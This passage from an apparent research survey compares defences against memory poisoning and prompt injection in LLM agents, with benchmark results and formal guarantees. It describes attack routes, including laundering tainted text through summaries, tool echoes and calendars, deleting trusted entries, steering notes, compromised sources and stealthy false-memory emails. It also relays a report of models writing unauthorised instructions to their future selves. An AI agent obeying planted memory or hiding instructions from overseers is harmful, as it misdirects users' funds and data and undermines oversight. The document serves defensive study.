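In the tax example, reading the attacker's email taints the first session, so the saved instruction to forward tax messages is also tainted. When the user mentions their income a hundred sessions later, the agent retrieves that instruction, which taints the new session. The model may still try to forward the message, but the monitor blocks the call.

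### The proof and its condition

The agent wrote the stored instruction after reading the attacker's email, so the first session was tainted by rules 1 and 2, and the memory entry was tainted by rule 3. The instruction can't affect the later session until the agent retrieves it, and retrieving it taints that session. Rule 4 allows the agent to send the user's message only from an untainted session, so the attack fails.

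This argument holds for any model, any wording of the email and any number of emails, so the certificate has no budget and no residual probability. It does assume complete taint propagation, meaning that the attacker's text never enters memory without its label. Das and colleagues exclude cases where the agent puts tainted content into an untainted entry.

Rule 3 already prevents the most obvious kind of laundering. The label comes from the session, not the text, so a summary the agent writes after reading the email is tainted however innocent it sounds. But text can still lose its label if it leaves the labelled system and comes back. Suppose the assistant copies the attacker's instruction into a calendar event, and a week later reads it through a calendar tool that the developers haven't listed as a source. The new session stays untainted, so the assistant can send email.

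The proof also assumes that an attack works by getting the model to read a malicious entry, but an attacker could gain by removing a legitimate one. The extracted-facts design reconciles new facts with old ones, so a malicious email could lead it to drop a stored instruction such as "only ever send tax documents to my accountant" as out of date. A later session would retrieve nothing tainted, because the deletion leaves no entry behind. The four rules cover writing but not deletion. The monitor could close this gap by leaving a tainted marker wherever a tainted session deletes or changes an entry.

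Das and colleagues call their result noninterference. That term usually means that changing the untrusted data can't change the protected behaviour, but the policy gives a weaker, one-sided property. An attacker can't cause the agent to send a message but can stop it from sending one, because the policy blocks the user's own messages whenever the agent retrieves any email from memory. Even without an attacker, the agent can no longer read an email and then reply to it.

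### Why CaMeL and FIDES stop at the end of a run

Two well-known systems use finer labels, so the agent can still act after it has handled untrusted text. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a program for the task. The second has no tools and extracts values from emails and web pages. An email can therefore supply a meeting time but can't add a step to the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the software checks this record before every tool call.

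FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes but hides untrusted results from it. If the user asks it to send the latest three emails to a colleague on Slack, the planner receives a variable name instead of the emails and passes that name to the messaging tool, so the text of the emails does not influence the choice of tool or recipient. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both systems to the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

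Both systems track labels within a single run. If the agent saves a value to memory as plain text, the label is lost by the next session. The problem is worse if memory entries go into the system prompt. Costa and colleagues assume that system messages are trusted, so a poisoned entry would start the new run with the most trusted label.

This limit comes from how the systems were built, not from the method. The formal model behind FIDES already labels data that tools write to a shared store, so a developer could keep those labels between runs. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) does something similar. Suppose that on Monday a user asks their agent to fetch a supplier's invoice, and the invoice contains an attacker's account number. SPA stores the invoice with an untrusted label. On Tuesday, the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner sees only a description of the stored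 invoice and writes a complete plan to retrieve it, take the account number and pay. Before any of the plan runs, a checker finds that it would pass an untrusted value to the payment tool and rejects it.

In a test that spread tasks over several queries, 0.2% of attacks on SPA succeeded. The rate was only 0.3% with label checking switched off, so the test is weak evidence that the labels help. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used barely tests delayed poisoning.

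### MemLineage: labels from ancestry

MemLineage, a system by Ouyang and Hou, labels each memory entry based on the entries it was derived from. It signs every entry with the writer's private key, using a digital signature rather than an HMAC tag, and the signature covers the entry's content, label and list of parents. MemLineage also adds a fingerprint of each entry to a Merkle log, a tree of hashes whose top value changes if anyone alters an earlier record. Deleting an entry adds a record to the log instead of removing one.

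The list of parents forms a derivation graph. When the agent writes a new entry c, the software links it to each entry p that was in the model's context, and gives the link a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much p influenced c. Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content, and the new entry takes the worst label among its strongly linked parents:

label(c) = max of label(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ.

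The theorem is that if a chain of entries starts with an untrusted one and every link has a weight above the threshold τ, the last entry is also untrusted. The proof goes link by link. When a link's weight is above τ, the child's label is the maximum of a set that includes the parent's label, so the child of an untrusted parent can't be more trusted than the parent. The monitor then blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted entries but still lets the agent use those entries to answer questions.

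Ouyang and Hou report the following attack success rates.

| Defence | Entry signed with an unregistered key | Entry signed with the agent's own key | Entry laundered through a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MemLineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results come from scripted runs without a language model, so each cell can only be 0% or 100%. They show that the code follows the rule. There is less evidence from real models. In a two-session test, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The MemLineage result is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

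The result also depends on how the software sets the weights. In the scripted runs, every entry in the context counted as a parent with weight 1. This preserves all taint, but it also marks anything the agent writes after retrieving one web page as untrusted, even if the page didn't influence it.

To be more selective, Ouyang and Hou let a second language model estimate the influence, so the guarantee depends on its estimates. Suppose its scores over five successive summaries are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the last link is too weak and the fifth summary loses its label, because MemLineage fully trusts any entry without strong parents. Ouyang and Hou found that all three of the ways they tried to exploit this worked under the default settings. Stricter settings stopped them, but one of those settings also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had entered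 directly, because it had no parents either.

### Three ways to launder an entry

Louck argues that a defence is unsafe if an attacker can raise an entry's label without a trusted party's consent. He calls such a defence malleable and describes three ways an attacker can raise the label.

The first is the agent's own summary, such as the earlier note about backups. If the software doesn't record that the note came from the web page, its origin is lost.

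An attacker can also use a trusted tool to hide where data came from. Suppose the agent takes an account number from a web page and passes it to the company's supplier lookup, which repeats the number in its reply. If the system records only that last step, it will list the trusted tool as the number's source, which is accurate but misleading.

Third, the attacker can manufacture agreement by planting the same account number on several web pages. A defence that counts matching entries then treats the copies as confirmation.

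### How TMA-NM works

Louck's defence is called TMA-NM, for Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable. It has four mechanisms.

The monitor first labels each entry when the agent writes it, according to the channel the content came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action, the agent's own notes may inform its answers, and outside content may not justify any action. The text has no effect on the label, so a web page that says "verified by finance" is still labelled as outside content.

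Second, labels carry over to anything derived from the entry. A summary of a web page is as untrusted as the page. The monitor can't track data inside a tool, so it gives the tool's output the least trusted label among its inputs. So if the account number came from a web page, the supplier lookup's reply is untrusted.

The third mechanism gives untrusted information a legitimate way to cause an action. Two independent trusted sources must confirm the value, or the user must approve the action. Sources are independent if they have different cryptographic identities, different administrators and no shared source of data. Ten web pages that agree don't count as confirmation, because none of them is trusted. The user's approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once, so an attacker can't obtain approval for one payment and then swap the account number.

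Finally, TMA-NM logs every decision in a chain of hashes so that later changes are detectable. The log helps with audits but doesn't block attacks. When Louck removed each mechanism in turn, losing the log changed neither security nor utility. Without the labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, and without the route for confirmed information, utility fell from 96% to 77%.

### Three theorems about a small model

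Louck's three theorems concern the small model mentioned earlier, with three memory slots and at most two sessions:

- **T1:** any gate that decides from an entry's content, or from a record of derivation that depends on content, allows some laundered entry to cause an action.
- **T2:** without labels set at the time of writing, the safety property fails.
- **T3:** with such labels and the two-source rule, the safety property holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

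The first theorem is too broad as worded, because a gate that blocks everything makes the same decision whatever the content, and no attack gets past it. The model checker found only that an attack can defeat the gates in the model by writing an untrusted entry, paraphrasing it and then acting on it. The second theorem has a similar limit, which Louck acknowledges by calling the labels necessary "within the model". An agent that asked the user before every action could be safe without the labels.

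Louck uses induction to extend T3 to longer histories. The ordinary check starts from an empty memory and follows every possible sequence of steps. The inductive check starts from every state that satisfies a certain condition, including states the model could never reach, and tests whether any single step breaks the condition. If none does, no sequence of steps can break it, however long.

The model checker did this only for the small model. Louck extends the result by hand to any number of slots and sessions, by going through the four possible steps:

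- Writing fills an empty slot, so it can't affect an entry that has already caused an action.
- Paraphrasing changes an entry's wording and its recorded derivation, and the gate reads neither.
- Raising an entry's label requires two independent trusted sources.
- Acting requires the gate's permission, and the gate's rule is the same as the safety property.

None of these reasons depends on the size of the memory, and the argument is simple enough to be convincing, although no proof assistant has checked it. The last step holds because the gate allows only safe actions by definition, so the theorem mainly shows that the model contains no way around the gate. A real agent's safety depends on whether its labels are correct and its gate can detect which entries influenced an action.

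### The benchmark and its stand-ins

Louck tested five defences on eight models from six companies. There were 192 trials of each attack, 24 per model. The laundering column gives the average for the three kinds of laundering.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring entries by content | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage, in the style of MemLineage | 0% | 47% |
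| Single-run labels, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that had trusted confirmation. For each kind of attack, 0 successes in 192 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2%. TMA-NM also blocked every attempt when Louck reproduced the email attack from Das and colleagues, which succeeded 78% of the time without a defence.

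Louck built simplified versions of the rival defences instead of testing the published systems. Each version applied a fixed rule, so the models affected only how often the agent attempted the action, and the results follow almost directly from the rules. Without a defence, the summary attack succeeded 74% of the time, the tool echo 68% and manufactured agreement 61%. The lineage rule always allowed the first two and always blocked the third, which gives an average success rate of 47%.

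The stand-in rules are also unfavourable to the systems they represent. The stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as trusted, so it performs exactly as if there were no defence. That is a fair representation of either system when a developer adds memory without labels, but not when the developer keeps the labels. The lineage stand-in assumes that a summary has lost its link to the source, and then trusts the summary. MemLineage would also trust it if its judge missed the link. In MemLineage's own headline test, however, every retrieved entry counted as a parent, and the system blocked the laundered summary.

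Louck also tested a stricter lineage rule, which blocked entries of unclear origin, on three models. It cut the summary attack's success rate from 78% to zero. The tool echo attack still succeeded 74% of the time, which makes it stronger evidence against lineage rules than the summary attack. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

### A note that sways a choice

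Suppose a company has two suppliers, Acme and Northgate, whose account numbers are in both the company's records and the bank's. The user tells the agent to pay whichever invoice is still outstanding. An attacker has planted an untrusted note in memory that says "Northgate's invoice has already been settled." The note contains no account number and doesn't mention Acme, but it leads the agent to pay Acme.

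TMA-NM appears to allow this payment. Its gate checks whether any untrusted entry "pushes" the value that matters for security, here Acme's account number. If pushing means supplying the value, the gate allows the payment because the note doesn't supply the number. If it means influencing the choice, the gate checks whether two independent trusted sources confirm the number. The company's records and the bank both confirm that the account belongs to Acme, so the gate allows the payment even though neither has confirmed that Acme is owed money.

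Louck states the guarantee more broadly, as preventing untrusted content from causing a consequential action without trusted confirmation or the user's approval. But the note did cause this payment, in the ordinary sense of "cause". Louck acknowledges that the gate needs a reliable way to trace which entries an agent used and can miss a value the model pieces together from fragments in its context. The note is a harder case because even perfect tracing of the account number would lead only to trusted sources.

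MemLineage would probably allow the payment too, since it checks the entries that the call's arguments mention and then whether a trusted source supports each argument. FIDES could allow it through a deliberate exception. Its planner can ask an isolated model a yes-or-no question about hidden text. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept the answer for a consequential action because an attacker controls only one bit of it, but one bit is enough to choose between two suppliers.

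SPA blocks the payment because it also labels the decision. The plan would have to contain a condition such as "if Northgate's invoice is settled, pay Acme, otherwise pay Northgate". SPA gives every step inside a condition a label no higher than that of the data the condition depends on:

label(step) = lowest of the labels of the values it uses and of the conditions it runs under.

The condition depends on the untrusted note, so both payments are untrusted, even though both account numbers are trusted. The checker rejects the plan before it runs. This works because the planner never reads the note, so the choice has to appear in the plan, where the checker can inspect it. If the model read the note and then produced only a request to pay Acme, the plan would contain no condition to label.

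The session policy of Das and colleagues would also block the payment if the developers had listed the payment tool as a sink. Retrieving the note taints the session, whatever the note contains. Jiang and colleagues use a similar pair of notes, "invoice overdue" and "already settled", to prove that a gate tracking only copied data can't stop untrusted text from affecting whether the agent acts.

The harm in this case is limited because the money goes to a supplier the company already trusts. But a supplier could use such notes to get paid early or twice, and a competitor could use them to delay someone else's payment. The more such choices an agent makes, the more bits of influence an attacker has over its actions.

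### How taint spreads through memory

The rules that block a payment influenced by untrusted memory can also mark most of memory as untrusted, because they spread taint labels and never remove them. Under the session policy, any entry written in a tainted session is tainted. A session that retrieves that entry becomes tainted too, as does every entry written in that session afterwards.

How quickly taint spreads depends on the memory design. If the agent loads its whole list of memories at every turn, one tainted entry taints every later session, and the agent can't send email again until somebody deletes that entry. A sliding window drops old text but has a similar problem, because each session that contains a tainted passage adds more tainted text to the history.

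Taint spreads more slowly with vector search because it retrieves only eight chunks. Suppose it picks them at random. If 5% of the store is tainted, the chance that at least one of the eight is tainted is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. At 20% tainted, it is 83%. If the store starts with 100 entries, five of them tainted, and gains one entry per session, about half of it would be tainted by the time it reached 230 entries, even if the agent never read another email. Real retrieval picks related entries, so the taint might stay within a few topics for longer.

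In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider session-wide taint sound but unusable, because one web excerpt taints everything the session saves. They label individual items instead and accept some loss of soundness. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the same trade-off and calls for research on labels that survive summarising without restricting the agent too much.

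Ouyang and Hou compared two rules on 13 tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted information, such as paying a genuine bill with an untrusted note in the context. A rule that treated the whole context as untrusted blocked all 13. A rule that checked each argument of the tool call separately kept out every value the attacker supplied and still let the agent complete nine of the tasks, in some cases by replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted source. But a rule that checks only the arguments would also allow the payment to Acme, because Acme's account number is genuine.

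## What happens when attackers aim at the assumptions instead of the proof?

An attacker can't make a correct theorem false, but can look for a system where the theorem's assumptions don't hold. For a voting bound, the easiest assumption to break is the limit on bad entries, because a persistent attacker can keep writing more. Rules about origin don't assume such a limit, but they depend on software that labels everything correctly and, where they allow exceptions, on reviewers who approve only what is safe. They also protect only against the harms they specify. Rewording a malicious email does little against a defence that ignores wording, yet most published tests change only the wording.

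### What an automated search found

Das and colleagues ran their search for malicious emails separately against each defence, so the attacks had up to 40 rounds to adapt to it. Besides the taint policy, which blocks outgoing email once a session has touched untrusted content, they tested three simpler defences. One stores only the user's own messages. Another stores nothing more in a session once the agent has read the inbox. The third cuts every entry to 80 characters. These are the attack success rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions:

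| Defence | Explicit list | Extracted facts | Vector search | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Store only user messages | not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Store nothing after reading the inbox | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 80 characters per entry | 85% | 20% | 30% | not applicable |
| Taint policy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers set the limit at 80 characters because that was less than a fifth of the average length of successful emails in a small sample, but nothing had forced those emails to be short. Under the limit, the search found instructions short enough to fit, and on the explicit list they succeeded as often as attacks did with no defence. On GPT-5-mini, the same limit cut the explicit-list rate from 15% to zero, so a developer who tested only that model would have thought the limit worked.

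Some attacks got past the two storage rules, which should also have scored zero because text that never enters memory can't come back out of it. The agent may have read the malicious email again in the later session, which a storage rule doesn't prevent. Gemini sent the data in 5% of runs even when it had no memory. The taint policy covers this case because reading the inbox also blocks sending.

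The policy's zero attack success rates are the best results against adaptive attacks for any defence in this benchmark, but the evidence is weaker than 60 runs per result suggests. Each set of 60 runs used only five optimised emails, one per topic, on four test cases with three repetitions. Even if the runs were independent, zero successful attacks in 60 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 5%.

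The search could also change only the sender name, subject and body, all of which the policy ignores. The proof assumes complete taint tracking, but there were few ways to test that assumption because the assistant had no calendar or shared document through which an instruction could lose its label.

### The label that didn't reach the check

In their rerun, Jiang and colleagues found that taint tracking failed in the published code. The table shows the attack success rate without a defence and then with the taint policy, for the three models on which some attacks succeeded despite the policy.

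| Memory design | GLM-5 | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 10% → 10% | 35% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Extracted facts | 15% → 10% | 5% → 5% | 5% → 5% |
| Vector search | 10% → 0% | 35% → 0% | 60% → 0% |
| Sliding window | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 75% → 0% |

If each figure is based on twenty cases, the policy reduced successful attacks in the table from 63 to 6. But with extracted facts, it was barely better than no defence.

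Jiang and colleagues trace the four GLM-5 successes to the mismatch, described earlier, between the email search tool and the sending tool. They don't explain the single successes on Qwen and Gemma.

If Das and colleagues tested the same version of the code, their search could have found this flaw but didn't. That would not be surprising, because the flaw matters only when the agent uses the search tool and then tries to send something. A developer could find it more easily, without any malicious email, by calling each tool that reads outside content and checking that the program then refuses to send.

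Labels can survive ordinary use when the monitor keeps them separate from the text. Louck tested TMA-NM, the defence that requires two independent trusted sources or the user's approval, on tasks where the agent made several tool calls in a row. The monitor passed each value's label from one call to the next. Attacks succeeded in 61.7% of episodes without a defence and in none of 128 with TMA-NM. The labels also survived when the agent stored its memories in Mem0, which rewrites entries as it saves them. Half of the attacks in that test succeeded without a defence and none of 96 with TMA-NM. Both tests used prepared attacks, so they checked the tracking only on paths Louck had anticipated.

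### A trusted source that lies

Louck's guarantees all assume that TMA-NM's channel labels are correct. An attacker who takes over a trusted channel therefore doesn't need to launder anything.

Louck simulated this on three models by having compromised sources vouch for a malicious value. No attack succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Requiring three sources brought the rate back to zero.

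But when the two sources shared a provider, a monitor that only counted sources let through 67% of attacks, while one that treated the shared provider as a single source let through none. The second monitor needs a record of the connection, however. If a company's supplier register and its bank-confirmation service both copy their data from the same outside firm, and nobody has recorded this, an attacker can defeat the two-source rule by compromising that firm.

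The result for a single compromised source is also limited, because Louck's test had compromised sources confirm a value, not supply it. TMA-NM's gate requires confirmation only if an untrusted entry supplied the value. If an attacker controls the supplier register and the agent gets an account number directly from it, the monitor labels the number as trusted, so the gate lets the payment through without a second source. Louck does name a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk.

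Louck's largest test, with 4,032 trials on eight models, did not aim at these weak points. Its scripted attacks were either blatant, disguised, or from what Louck calls a white-box attacker, who knows how TMA-NM works. None succeeded against TMA-NM. Without a defence, the blatant attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time, the disguised ones 27.6% and the white-box ones 22.2%.

The white-box attacker used that knowledge to add false claims of approval to the malicious text, such as a note that finance had verified it. TMA-NM ignores such claims, so these attacks could not change a label. They were also the least effective of the three kinds against an undefended agent. If the trials were split equally among the three kinds, TMA-NM had to stop only about 300 white-box attempts that would otherwise have worked.

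The monitor in this study decided which entry a value came from by comparing text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade the comparison by obscuring the value. An attacker who studied the design would have examined this step, but the attack scripts were fixed in advance, so they could not switch to obscuring the value after a failed attempt. Louck's main benchmark instead used the labels from the channels, which removes this weakness but still depends on the assumption that the labels are right.

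The assumptions may fail without an attacker. The session policy leaves a summary untainted if the agent has read nothing untrusted before writing it, but the agent itself can be the source of an unauthorised instruction. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), relays OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that some of its models wrote such instructions into their own summaries during training.

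### Content that takes another route

A monitor can act only on what passes through it. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* shows this with its detector, which searches the log of an agent's tool calls for a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. Some agents look up memories by calling a tool, but in others the surrounding software finds relevant memories and puts them in the model's context, so the log contains no lookup for the detector to find.

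On GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks on an agent of the first kind and none of the 57 successful attacks on an agent of the second kind. Across the study's tests of agents of the second kind, attacks succeeded 50 to 82% of the time. This range shows that attacks still work on such agents, but it doesn't measure how often attacks evade the detector, because the tests were designed so that the detector would have no lookup to find.

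The study concerns detectors and doesn't break any certificate, but a taint policy could have the same gap. With vector search and extracted facts, the benchmark's software adds memories at every turn without a request from the agent. If the monitor detected retrieval only through tool calls, a tainted entry could reach the model without the session being marked as tainted. Making the retrieval software report every entry it adds would fix this.

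Another route leads back to the original document. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a false compliance rule in a document store. The rule required agents to forward outgoing email to an outside address. The agent saved it to memory in the first session. Three sessions later, the user asked the agent to review the stored policies and draft a status email.

Leong tested a defence that removed the agent's tool for reading memories back. It reduced the attack's success rate to zero on eight of nine open-weight models, with 40 runs for each. But three other models, from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, reconstructed the rule from the document store, and the attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of their runs.

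The set-up made this easy because the store held only three documents, two of them the attacker's, and in the main experiment nearly every search returned all three. A model searching a company's full archive would find the false rule less often. The defence also had no certificate. Still, a defence that covers only the memory store would fail in the same way if the poisoned document remained available and nothing labelled it as untrusted. Deleting the bad memory wouldn't help either, because the agent could save the false rule again.

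### An approval given by mistake

PerMIT, a system by Jiang and colleagues, has a gate that keeps untrusted memory away from the main model and out of tool calls until a reviewer approves the exact text. The reviewer may be the user or a language model, and no theorem can guarantee that either will decide well.

To test the gate, the researchers placed poisoned text in memory and ran the agent. They then tried to pass the attacker's address to the email tool themselves, so that success didn't depend on the agent following the poisoned text. With a language model as the reviewer, no attack succeeded on any of seven models. For four of those models, they also reported results with the gate approving every request.

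| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, weakest memory design | 0% | 20% | 25% | 80% |
| PerMIT, approving every request | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| PerMIT, language model as reviewer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks failed on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even without PerMIT, so the result of zero successful attacks with it is not evidence for or against the defence. On Kimi-K2.5, most of the improvement came before any review. PerMIT uses a separate model to read untrusted memory, and Jiang and colleagues note that this model may return clean text or refuse, which leaves the reviewer nothing harmful to judge.

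If these figures also rest on twenty cases each, only four attacks in 80 succeeded when the gate approved everything. A reviewer who decided those four by tossing a coin would have a one-in-sixteen chance of stopping all four. Three reviewers let no attacks succeed, which is better evidence than a single reviewer's result, but they all faced the same small set of attacks.

An attack success rate of zero without a defence can also depend on what the user asks the agent to do. In Leong's tests, GPT-5.4 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs where the user asked for a draft, but the attack succeeded in all 20 runs where the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it. With the same change in request, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful attacks in 40 runs to six in 20.

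A determined attacker would write text that reviewers tend to approve. Jiang and colleagues did not search for such text against live reviewers and leave the question open. Karunanidhi's filter accepted every one of 360 false memories, which suggests that a language model may have difficulty rejecting plausible, ordinary-looking lies.

An attacker could also spread the deception over several approvals. Once the user approves an address for the email tool, PerMIT lets the agent use it with that tool again for any purpose. The user might approve an address for a dinner invitation and, weeks later, a note about keeping the same person informed. Each approval looks reasonable, but nobody reviews the two together. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that separately approved values can combine this way but have not tested such attacks. TMA-NM's single-use approvals are safer here because each covers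 one action.

Mistakes spread further in PerMIT's shared memory because others can use an entry unchecked once it gains community approval. Jiang and colleagues prove that a poisoned entry gains this approval with probability at most 0.9% per attempt, assuming that the attacker controls no more than two identities and that honest reviewers catch poisoned entries at least 60% of the time.

In simulations, none of nine attack strategies exceeded the ceiling on an attack's chance of success, including some that adapted to the reviewers' decisions. Adapting still helped a great deal. In one comparison, an attacker who stopped showing an entry after its first rejection succeeded about 43 times as often as one who carried on. The ceiling applies to each attempt separately, so an attacker who made 100 independent attempts and reached the ceiling each time would have a 59% chance of succeeding at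 least once.

The simulated reviewers caught poison at a fixed rate regardless of how the attacker worded it, so the simulation couldn't measure the effect of better wording. It did show that the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a practical concern if the reviewers all run the same model, since text that gets past one may get past the rest.

In a live test, communities of agents built up shared knowledge, and a single model family did all the reviewing in each run. The researchers submitted 12 malicious entries by hand, and the communities approved none of them. That is encouraging, but zero in 12 is compatible with a true approval rate of up to 22%, and nobody had tuned the entries against the reviewers.

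### Harms outside the theorem

An attacker can cause harm that the theorem doesn't cover without violating any of its assumptions. TMA-NM restricts actions but lets untrusted memory inform answers. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, and says this is by design.

A biased answer can still lead to a payment. Suppose a planted entry says a supplier has changed its bank account. TMA-NM stops the agent from paying the new account without confirmation, but the agent can still give the user the new number when asked. TMA-NM shows the source of untrusted memories alongside an answer, which may warn a careful user. If the user misses the warning and makes the transfer in their own banking app, no gate checks the payment.

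PerMIT covers more of this harm because unapproved text can't reach the main model, though false text that gets approved can still influence its answers. Sharma's vote addresses false answers directly, but only while the attacker has few entries in the pool.

Users may also never learn that their agent's memory has changed. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that plant a false fact or preference without the agent mentioning it. They built MemGhost, which trains a language model to write emails that carry out these attacks. The training uses a stand-in for the victim's agent, so the attacker can send a single email without having seen how the real agent responds.

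Each test put one such email among harmless ones on a real mail server. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, didn't reveal this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a later session because of the memory. MemGhost succeeded in 49 of 56 cases on the agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 on an agent built with the Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues report that it remained effective against several kinds of defence, including input filters and protections built into the model.

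They assume that users see the agent's replies but not its tool calls, and rarely open its memory files. This seems realistic for most people. Agents may also check email on a schedule while the user is away and send a message only if something looks urgent, so there may be no reply to read.

A taint policy that worked as designed would mark these memories as untrusted and stop them from triggering an outgoing message. It wouldn't alert the user to them, and the agent could keep using them in its answers for months. The monitor could report every change to memory without relying on the model to mention it. A user who read the reports might then catch the false entry.

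## What do the guarantees cost in usefulness, computing and human attention?

An agent that never sends email is safe from the email attack, but it can't answer a user's mail. A comparison of defences must therefore include utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defence on. Some defences also require extra model calls, and some interrupt the user for approval.

### Seven kinds of email task

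Das and colleagues tested their four defences on seven types of harmless task. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed with vector-search memory. The scores differ by multiples of five points, which suggests 20 tasks of each type, so the difference between 95 and 100 is probably one task.

| Task | No defence | Store only user messages | Store nothing after reading the inbox | 80 characters per entry | Taint policy |
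|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact the user mentioned in an earlier session | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall a fact after about a million tokens (word fragments) of other text | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall the agent's own earlier suggestion | 95 | 25 | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| Recall something from a session in which the agent read the inbox | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Read an email and send a reply the user dictates | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
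| Reply using a fact from a session in which the agent read the inbox | 95 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Reply using a fact from an earlier, trusted session | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| **Average** | 99 | 89 | 71 | 89 | 71 |
| **Harmonic mean** | 99 | 70 | 0 | 88 | 0 |

Because the taint policy bans sending once the agent has read the inbox, the agent can't open a meeting invitation and reply "see you at 4pm", even if the user dictated the reply. The average falls only from 99 to 71 because most other task types are unaffected, but the harmonic mean falls from 99 to 0.

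The harmonic mean of seven scores is 7 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

HM = 7 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₇).

As any one score approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the harmonic mean falls towards zero, however good the other scores are. An arithmetic mean of 71 could describe an assistant that completes 71% of every type of task, or one that does five types almost perfectly and always fails at two others. The harmonic mean is 71 for the first assistant and 0 for the second.

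The harmonic mean doesn't show which tasks failed. The taint policy and the rule against storing anything after reading the inbox both score 71 and 0, but the first stops replies and the second stops the agent from remembering. The harmonic mean can also exaggerate small differences. Storing only user messages scores 70 on Gemini and 0 on GPT-5-mini, mainly because recall of the agent's own suggestions was 25% on the first model and 0% on the second.

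The taint policy's score of 100 on the last type of task looks wrong, because those tasks involve reading an email and then replying, which Das and colleagues expected the policy to block. The flaw that Jiang and colleagues found in the policy's code might explain the score. If the policy had blocked these tasks too, its average would have been 56.

### The best defence depends on the user

Few people use an email assistant for all seven types of task equally. Das and colleagues therefore defined three profiles, which give each type a different weight. Applying those weights to the scores above gives these results for Gemini with vector search:

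| Defence | Attack success rate | Mostly recall | Balanced | Mostly email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Store only user messages | 5% | 87 | 94 | 90 |
| Store nothing after reading the inbox | 5% | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| 80 characters per entry | 30% | 94 | 92 | 90 |
| Taint policy | 0% | 90 | 84 | 72 |

For the recall-heavy user, Das and colleagues recommend storing nothing after the agent reads the inbox. For the other two users, they recommend storing only user messages. For the recall-heavy user, however, the taint policy loses only one more point of utility than their recommendation and provably lowers the attack success rate from 5% to zero. If it also blocked the last type of task, its score would be 84. For the email-heavy user, the taint policy loses at least 18 more points than storing only user messages, and the proof may not seem worth that loss.

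The weights are guesses, because Das and colleagues looked for data on what people ask such assistants to do and found none they could justify using. They considered a finding that about 38% of business emails get a reply, but it describes people writing to each other, not what they would delegate to an agent. Even the email-heavy profile gives 30% of the weight to recalling facts after a million tokens, and none of the defences affected that task with this memory design. Somebody who mainly wants help with replies would therefore lose more than the table suggests.

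### PerMIT and the ideal reviewer

PerMIT asks a reviewer for approval instead of banning sending outright. Jiang and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark, and these are the harmonic means:

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search, no defence | 82 | 67 | 54 | 99 |
| Vector search, taint policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PerMIT, ideal reviewer | 96 | 91 | 90 | 86 |
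| PerMIT, agent's own model as reviewer | 90 | 87 | 89 | 79 |
| PerMIT, Qwen-3.5-2B as reviewer | 80 | 77 | 67 | 73 |
| PerMIT, Qwen-3.5-4B as reviewer | 77 | 78 | 50 | 80 |

On three of the four models, PerMIT with an ideal reviewer scored higher than an undefended agent. An approval step can't make an agent better at remembering, so the gain probably comes from the separate model that PerMIT uses to search memory. The fourth model, GPT-5.4, already scored almost perfectly with vector search and lost 13 points with PerMIT.

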